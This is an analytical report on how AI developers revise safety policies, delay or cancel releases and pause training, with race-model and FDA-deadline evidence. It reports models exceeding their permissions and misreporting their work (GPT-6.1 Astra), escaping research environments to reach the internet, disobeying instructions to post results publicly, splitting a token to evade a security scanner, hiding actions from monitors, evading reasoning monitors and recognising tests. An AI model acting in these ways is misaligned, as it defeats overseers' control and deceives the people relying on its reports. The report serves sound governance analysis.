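Revisions to safety frameworks also provide evidence of how companies adjust their standards in response to rivals. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI set four conditions for making such an adjustment. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The comparison is presumably with the rival's safeguards, though OpenAI does not specify this in the announcement.

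A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if an attacker can already get the same help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent little harm while still blocking some legitimate requests. This assumes that the rival's model is as capable and as easy to obtain.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. More generally, Stelling and colleagues point out that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to weaken across the industry.

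In a made-up example, four companies each block 95% of dangerous requests, and a fifth releases an equally capable model that blocks only 20%. Under a clause like OpenAI's, each of the four could lower its own figure to 50% and still be more protective than the fifth. Each could also argue that this added little to the overall risk, because the fifth company's model was already easier for attackers to misuse. One careless release would then have lowered the standard at four companies without any of them breaking its policy. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent harmful adjustments, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and it would measure any increase in risk from a baseline that the rival had already raised.

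The promise to publicly acknowledge any adjustment is the most useful of the four conditions for outsiders, because they could hold OpenAI to it. The clause covers safeguards, not testing time, but a company that can lower its safeguards because of a rival could use the same reasoning to shorten its tests.

In another part of the update, OpenAI wrote that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its evaluations had to keep up. It had therefore built a growing set of automated tests, which it would supplement with "deep dives" led by experts. This supports what the company told the Financial Times about o3, which it released the day after the update. It also means OpenAI designed its tests at least partly to suit the pace of its releases.

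The update also removed persuasion from the framework, less than a year after GPT-4o had marginally reached medium risk in that category. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Nine days later it began rolling out the sycophantic update. Flattery and persuasion are different problems, but the episode showed that OpenAI could launch a model without testing whether it followed a rule in the Model Spec.

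The clause may not survive OpenAI's rewriting of the framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped a pledge from its safety policy. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic separates the measures it will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

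Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor quoted an executive who had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was changing the policy because of how a rival might behave.

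Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and some of the protections in the old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve. The thresholds had also turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

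This is an admission that the studies most likely to resolve the uncertainty are slow, and that new models can come out quickly enough to make them out of date. A few more days before a release would make little difference to a trial that long.

#### What remains of the pledge

Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, and Anthropic would delay until it matched them. To count as "highly capable", a model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

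If Anthropic and a less careful rival were a month apart, neither situation would apply. The promise is therefore weakest when the race is close, which is also when commercial pressure to shorten testing is likely to be strongest.

Anthropic also introduced Risk Reports, which explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it has decided to go ahead. It publishes them every three to six months rather than with each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis.

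#### The response from critics

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reviewed the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would attract attention and signal that the danger was serious, whereas a report that admits a high risk but defends the release would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

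Yet Williams and Freund ended up with a more positive view than they had started with. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old pledge had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version of the policy, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version, in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI published its own competitor clause six months later. Williams and Freund thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to retain a promise it would not follow, and they noted that it had not lowered any existing protections.

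Mowshowitz was less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he treated the change as a matter of trust because Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund partly agreed, writing that many people had understood the pause pledge as binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them.

The timing also invites suspicion. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, after finding that its automated tests could no longer easily rule out that the model had reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job. Nineteen days later, it replaced that threshold with the much higher one of compressing two years of progress into one. It also dropped its commitment that, once a model crossed the old threshold, it would make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable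 level. This doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to make releases easier. It had described the problem in the system card, and it wrote the sabotage report anyway. But a company that can revise its own rules can remove a threshold as its models approach it, and outsiders can only judge the reasons it gives.

Anthropic later softened the change. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the two situations the policy lists. This is still weaker than the original pledge, because Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking its word.

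## Releases that were delayed, restricted or cancelled over safety

Although Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, AI companies sometimes hold back a model. Between July 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each delayed a release, cancelled one or limited who could use a model, citing safety or security. These cases are evidence against the claim that companies always put launch dates ahead of safety, but the companies varied widely in how much they disclosed about their findings.

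### OpenAI's open-weight model

In 2025 OpenAI twice postponed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The first delay, from June to later in the summer, was unrelated to safety. On 11 July, Sam Altman wrote on X that the model would not come out the following week as planned, because OpenAI needed time for additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He said he didn't know how long this would take. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned July release.

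Altman mainly argued that a company can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If OpenAI finds a problem in ChatGPT, it can add a filter or restore an older version, as it did after the flattering GPT-4o update. With gpt-oss, testing before release was the last chance to prevent some kinds of misuse.

Altman did not say a test had failed. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a strong open-weight model called Kimi K2 at about the same time, so OpenAI may also have wanted to improve its own model, though there is no direct evidence of this. The delay cost OpenAI little immediate revenue because it was giving the model away.

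### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. In June, OpenAI limited initial access to GPT-5.6. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, both companies have partly restricted access to some models because of the models' growing hacking abilities. The outlet's headline on the June decision, "OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 access amid White House concerns", does not make clear whether officials asked for the limit or OpenAI expected them to object.

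A delay is stronger evidence than a restricted release that safety testing can override a deadline, because a company that restricts a release can still keep its launch date. OpenAI did this when it held back GPT-4o's voice features. Limiting access reduces the number of people who might misuse the model and lets the company learn from a small group of users first. But a company might also limit access because it is short of computing power, and it could describe the limit as a safety measure.

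### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its then-unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a model at this level could, with the right tools and access, find new security flaws and work out how to attack a protected system without a person guiding each step.

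OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then required Astra's training and tests to run in more isolated computing environments. On 18 August, a "significant number" of these workloads were still on hold until staff could move them. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so the stoppage did not affect safety tests and product development equally.

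OpenAI also began monitoring Astra whenever it was used with tools. When the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It said the wider security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures for either.

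OpenAI said it slowed down because of the finding about Astra and the breach of Hugging Face the month before, so outsiders can't tell whether the finding alone would have been enough. They also can't calculate how late Astra was, because the August post does not give an original release date.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the finding. Axios had reported two days earlier that only a small group of testers would get access to its full hacking abilities. The most severe rating in OpenAI's framework changed what the public received and how the company secured its research, but it did not delay the release for long.

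Restricting those abilities doesn't address everything testers found. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. A model that attacks without being asked could cause trouble for well-meaning users, whom an access limit would not exclude.

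### Meta's Muse

On 15 September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had delayed shipping Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reprints the post. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad* (2026) describes Muse as Meta's personal AI agent, so the delay may have concerned the software around a model as much as the model itself.

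Zuckerberg did not give the original launch date, say what was wrong with Muse or describe any tests. ETV Bharat's English report, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), says the delay allowed further safety testing and security reviews. His post does not mention extra testing of Muse, though that is a natural reading of it.

Zuckerberg used the delay to argue against an industry-wide slowdown, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for three days earlier. He replied that Meta had not asked everyone else to slow down first. In his view, companies already have good reasons to be careful, because customers don't want agents that disobey them and a company may be liable for harm its models cause.

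If Zuckerberg's account is complete, the delay is good evidence of voluntary restraint, because it lasted several months, longer than any testing window that outside evaluators have reported. But he disclosed it while arguing a point that it supported, and software products often run months late for ordinary reasons. Meta could also delay Muse without losing much current income, because it earns nearly all its money from advertising.

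### GPT-6.1 Astra

The best-documented decision not to release a model is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

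In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued projects without asking for permission and used external tools when doing so was unsafe. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work. She said OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent model may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

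In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reports that the company's own researchers raised the concerns. OpenAI confirmed that staff objected, executives listened and the planned launch did not happen, a full sequence that is missing from the accounts of rushed launches. But OpenAI did not publish the model's test scores, so outsiders can't compare it with models that passed.

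OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure. It had paused training of its most capable models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Another experimental model had got into an Australian health database. Altman had joined Amodei in calling for slower development, so releasing a model that OpenAI's own staff thought unsafe would have been awkward. The day after the announcement, technology executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House and Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's developer conference.

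OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation, so customers already had something new to buy. An agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work is also a poor product. A business would not want an agent that deletes accounting records without asking and then denies it.

#### The replacement

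OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after announcing the cancellation, so the product was late.

It isn't clear that the extra time fixed the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The new model may still be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but the quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had repaired the fault or decided to accept some of it.

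GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore indicate a decline, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI found that the new models were easier to talk out of their refusals, and partly fixed this by adjusting them before release.

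Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Competition may have influenced the launch date, but neither Bloomberg nor Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI cut testing short to meet that date.

### The pauses in training

Several companies also paused training in 2026. A pause in training does not by itself lengthen testing before release, and it can shorten testing if the company also suspends evaluations but keeps the launch date.

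In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen and attack its own research environments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that some other research and work on customer-facing products continued. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

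On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training exploited a configuration error and reached a public chatbot on the internet. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most capable models. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the incident does not directly explain Astra's cancellation.

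ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the conditions for restarting. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed these flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, but did not announce this until 23 October.

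OpenAI itself decided that it had met these conditions. A day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

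Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. It later told Axios that it had also postponed a stage of pre-training, the first and longest part of building a model, to strengthen safety. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays the statement to Axios, says that Anthropic had not suspended releases in general.

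OpenAI has since made delays a more regular part of its stated process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a requirement for safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed. Teams must also provide stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI acknowledges this will slow its releases. A safety case could help testers if the launch has to wait for it, but less so if the team must finish it by a date executives have already chosen.

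### The conditions under which companies held back

The table compares the six cases on four points. A dash means that the public record described above does not settle the point.

| Model | Finding before release | Recent public incident | Government pressure | Other products still earning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | None announced | None known | None known | Yes |
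| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Strong hacking ability | – | – | Yes |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | – | – | White House concerns | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Possible Critical hacking ability | Hugging Face breach | No known demand | Yes |
| Muse, announced September 2026 | None announced | – | None known | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeded permissions, misreported its work | Several | White House meeting the next day | Yes |

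Severity alone does not explain the decisions. GPT-6 Astra got the highest possible rating for hacking and was on sale within a month, while OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 over faults that Jain described in much milder terms. One reason may be that a company can reduce the danger from hackers by withholding some abilities from most users, but this doesn't work for a tendency to exceed instructions, which affects every customer who gives the model a task.

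In all six cases, the company kept earning from other products, which made waiting cheaper. Suppose a company earns $100 million a week from its current model and expects to earn $110 million a week from the next one. A week's delay would cost it $10 million. A start-up with no earlier model would lose the whole $110 million and might run out of money before finishing the tests.

Having an earlier product is not enough to make a company wait, though. OpenAI had one when it launched GPT-4o and o3, and those launches drew complaints about rushed testing. The public incidents of summer 2026 more clearly distinguish GPT-6.1 Astra from those launches. Models were also far more capable by then, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from embarrassment and how much from greater danger.

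### Delays without outside pressure

OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model is the one most likely to have been voluntary. There had been no public accident, no government is known to have objected, and developers were waiting for the model. But OpenAI could not withdraw the model once it was released, which gave the company an unusually good reason to be careful. Most of the launches that critics call rushed involved models that the company could still withdraw.

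Muse may be another, but without the dates of the delay, nobody outside Meta can tell whether it began before or after the summer's incidents. Liability, which Zuckerberg named as an incentive, is also outside pressure, even when no official or journalist is asking questions.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company used only internally and that could work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post some results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its restricted environment, then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In another incident, it split a password-like token into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

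OpenAI paused the model's internal use because of incidents like these. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed minor. OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before it published this account on 20 July.

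This pause therefore appears to predate the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI made it without any known outside demand, which shows that the company could act on a warning by itself. But only a limited number of OpenAI's own staff used the tool, and the pause affected no launch date or paying customers. OpenAI also wrote that its existing tests had missed the behaviour, so running them for longer might not have revealed it.

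### Whether harm had to become public first

People who trust voluntary processes can cite GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that launch dates do not always take priority over safety. OpenAI found a fault in testing, its researchers objected, and its executives gave up an October launch, although no law is known to have required them to. The company also paid for monitoring that increases computing use by 20%.

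Critics can point out that the two employees emailed executives about poor monitoring months before the breach. According to the New York Times report carried by DT Next, staff had raised such concerns for months, and managers brushed them aside or acted too slowly. OpenAI's August post supports part of the complaint, acknowledging that monitoring had focused on the work the company considered riskiest and had not covered all training and use of models with tools. OpenAI extended the monitoring after its models had attacked another company.

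The evidence on monitoring favours the critics, because monitoring changed only after the breach, despite earlier warnings. The GPT-6.1 Astra case fits the other reading better, because OpenAI stopped the release before that model had harmed any customer, but it did so when public attention was at its highest and a newly launched alternative was on sale.

In the public record, none of these six cases clearly involves a company whose testers asked for another month when it had a finished flagship model, a rival about to overtake it and no recent scandal. Such a case would be a harder test of a company's willingness to delay a release for safety. Other companies may have waited for their testers without saying so, since a company can move an unannounced launch date without telling anyone. Zuckerberg revealed the Muse delay only when it was useful to him.

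## What race models and drug approval suggest about deadlines

A company that wants its products to be safe can still test them less than it thinks wise, because a less careful rival might release first. Researchers have studied this incentive with mathematical models of races. Drug approval records add evidence on how hundreds of drugs turned out after officials approved them close to a deadline or well away from one. Neither the models nor the drug data measure AI companies.

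### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on how careful that team was. Their model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, or how quickly it could build the AI if it took no precautions. Each team gets a random value between 0 and µ.
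- µ is the largest possible capability, which sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
- e is enmity, or how much a team dislikes losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

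The team with the highest c − s wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose full precautions take four weeks longer than none. If skill can put one team up to four weeks ahead of another, µ is 1. If the lead can reach eight weeks, µ is 2, and skipping tests is less likely to change who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team also adds the same small amount of risk to the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. The gain and the loss balance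 when s × e/µ = 1/n, so:

s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the safety level. If there are two teams and µ and e both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

If both teams take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its AI works in 90% of those cases, which raises its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, and each can gain by cutting further until both reach 0.5. At that point, each team's expected payoff is only 0.25, half of what it was when both took full precautions. A team that raised its safety to 0.6 alone would win less often and get slightly less than 0.25, so neither has a reason to improve alone.

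The table applies the formulas to four cases. Each figure is the chance of disaster.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger.

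When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team only has to move fast enough to stay ahead of the second, so its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity level, e. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. AI companies are probably somewhere between the last two columns, since they publish test scores for released models but keep quiet about the next ones.

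Armstrong and colleagues assume that greater speed directly raises the chance of disaster, and nobody has measured how much risk a week of testing removes, so these percentages are not forecasts. The more useful result is that close competition can be enough to cause a rushed launch, even if nobody involved is careless or malicious.

### Where the race model fits AI releases poorly

The race that Armstrong and colleagues describe ends with one winner, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Cooperation is generally easier when the same companies interact repeatedly, because each can reward a careful rival and retaliate against a careless one. But a company in a perpetual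 race still has a reason to hurry, especially when its lead is small.

Being first may also be worth less than it is in the race model. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants to a market can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that some researchers think this often outweighs the advantage of being early. If OpenAI stood to gain only publicity by launching GPT-4o a day before Google's event, it could have waited two weeks without losing its place in the industry.

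Another objection is that a failure hurts the company that caused it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster affects every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race over many rounds in which teams that ignore safety move faster and save money, but bear the risk themselves.

Suppose the team that causes a disaster in the two-team example also receives a penalty equal to half the value of success. The equilibrium safety level then rises from 0.5 to about 0.83, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 17%. If the penalty equals the full value of success, both teams take full precautions.

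The objection therefore applies well to failures that customers can see and trace to one company, but less well to the most severe risks. Askell and colleagues give several reasons why companies may not bear the full cost of a failure: buyers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a company can't pay for damage greater than its resources.

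*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and all the players share the harm from a catastrophe. In the model, players deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. A company that expects its rival to deploy anyway can't escape the harm by waiting, so the size of the harm gives it little reason to wait.

### When rivals can cooperate on safety

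Companies could also agree to test properly and compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues treat this as a choice between cooperating, which means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and defecting. A company's decision depends on p, the probability it gives to its rival cooperating, and on four payoffs:

- a, if both cooperate
- b, if it cooperates and its rival defects
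- c, if it defects and its rival cooperates
- d, if both defect

The company should cooperate when p × a + (1 − p) × b is greater than p × c + (1 − p) × d. This is more likely when the company trusts its rival (high p), both gain a lot from cooperating (high a), being the only careful one does it little harm (b not too low), exploiting a careful rival brings little gain (low c), and both suffer if neither is careful (low d).

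In a made-up example, two companies can each test for four weeks or for one. If both test for four weeks, each earns 8. If both test for one week, each earns 4. If they choose differently, the one that tests for four weeks earns 2 and the other earns 10. Each company therefore earns 2 more by testing for one week, whatever its rival does, so a promise to test for four weeks is unlikely to last.

Now suppose that customers avoid a company that rushes alone, so it earns 7 instead of 10. Testing for four weeks pays better if the company thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Below that, it should still rush. Whether the companies test properly now depends on whether they trust each other, and it's hard to trust a rival that doesn't publish its testing dates.

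Askell and colleagues therefore think that companies can encourage cooperation by being open about their intentions and actions. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge increases danger, but they mean knowledge of rivals' progress. A company has a reason to hurry when it learns that a rival is close behind, though less of one if it also learns that the rival is testing for a month. A safety report can reveal both a company's progress and the length of its testing. OpenAI's clause about competitors shows how much one company's caution can depend on another's.

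Experience in other industries suggests that voluntary standards work better with some outside enforcement. Askell and colleagues compare two American programmes, one run by the nuclear power industry and one by chemical companies. Experts generally consider the nuclear programme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties. The comparison involves only two programmes in very different industries, so it can't show that enforcement made the difference.

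### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason these companies don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of failures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs before companies can sell them. But the FDA has its own deadlines, so researchers can study whether time pressure weakens a review by an outside authority.

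The deadlines date from a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers. The agency aims to decide on 90% of applications on time. It originally had 12 months to review a standard drug, but this was reduced to 10 after 1997. It has six months for a "priority" drug, such as one for a disease with no satisfactory treatment. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, no law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, but Congress considers how often it does when deciding whether to renew the fees. The agency could therefore lose staff if it misses too many.

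*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. KFF Health News reports that the study covered 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004. Of the 97 approved just before a deadline, 14 (14%) later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, compared with 7 of the other 216 (3%).

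Researchers often express such a difference as an odds ratio. The odds of a problem were 14 to 83 in the first group and 7 to 209 in the second, so the ratio is about five before adjusting for differences between the drugs.

Carpenter returned to the question with other co-authors and a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). They first examined when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Once the deadlines existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate fell sharply after the deadline. For standard drugs, the approval rate peaked in the twelfth month, then in the tenth after the deadline was moved to that month. Neither peak existed before the deadlines, which is good evidence that the deadlines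 changed the timing of decisions.

The 2012 study followed 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. It adjusted for the disease, the year of application, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. They also drew more safety alerts. The odds that a manufacturer would discontinue some form of the drug were 1.54 times as high, but that difference was not statistically significant.

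#### The dispute over the data

The FDA immediately rejected the 2008 findings, saying its own records of approval times differed from those in the study. Janet Woodcock, who directed its drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. Another official had authorised managers to miss a deadline if necessary.

*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, later challenged the 2012 study. They wrote that its data contained several clear errors and that it failed to account for obvious differences between the drugs that could explain the result. After correcting the data and accounting for these differences, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli worked for the FDA, so he had some interest in defending its reviews.

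Errors in dates matter a lot here because so few drugs had serious problems. If three of the 14 problem drugs approved near a deadline in the 2008 figures belonged in the other group, the rates would change from 14% and 3% to about 12% and 5%, and the gap would shrink from more than fourfold to about two and a half times. Small numbers also limit what the critics can conclude, since a study with few withdrawals can easily miss a real effect.

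Reviewers may also approve straightforward drugs early and take until the deadline over doubtful ones, in which case drugs approved near the deadline would have more problems even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter and his 2012 co-authors tried to address this by comparing such drugs with ones approved at a similar stage before the deadlines existed, and their results changed little. That helps, but it can't remove every difference between drugs from different periods. The evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA decided is much stronger than the evidence that they made its decisions less safe.

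#### What carries over to AI testing

The FDA's clock starts when a company submits its application, after it has run the main trials. A deadline therefore shortens the time for weighing the results and writing warnings, not the trials. The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues suggests that the harm may occur at this last stage. The closest equivalent at an AI company is the time its safety board has to consider test results, which was short for GPT-4o. The drug studies provide much less evidence about cutting the time for elicitation or for trials with people.

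The incentives also differ. An FDA reviewer earns nothing from a drug's sales, while an AI company's leaders set the launch date, judge the evidence and profit from the product. This is some reason to expect more pressure at an AI company. But the company can move its launch date without asking Congress, and it may lose customers if the product fails.

The study would be hard to repeat for AI models. Carpenter and his co-authors had application dates, approval dates and an official record of later warnings and withdrawals for hundreds of drugs. AI companies rarely publish when testing began, and there is no comparable record of harm from each model. Even good data would not show whether more time would have changed the outcome of any one AI launch. Carpenter likewise said of the drugs that nobody could point to a single case and say that two more months would have made the difference.

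If the drug findings are right, requiring an outside review may not be enough when the reviewers also face a penalty for being late. Carpenter suggested that Congress rely less on deadlines and pay for many more staff. Deadlines also get useful drugs to patients sooner. The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The drug studies are not evidence against a minimum testing period, because the deadlines they examine limit how long a reviewer may take, not how soon a company may release its product.

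## What changes when the law requires testing or disclosure

The first laws on advanced AI in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois mostly require a developer to write down how it deals with severe risks, follow what it wrote and report what it found. They don't make the developer wait for anyone's approval before releasing a model, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug.

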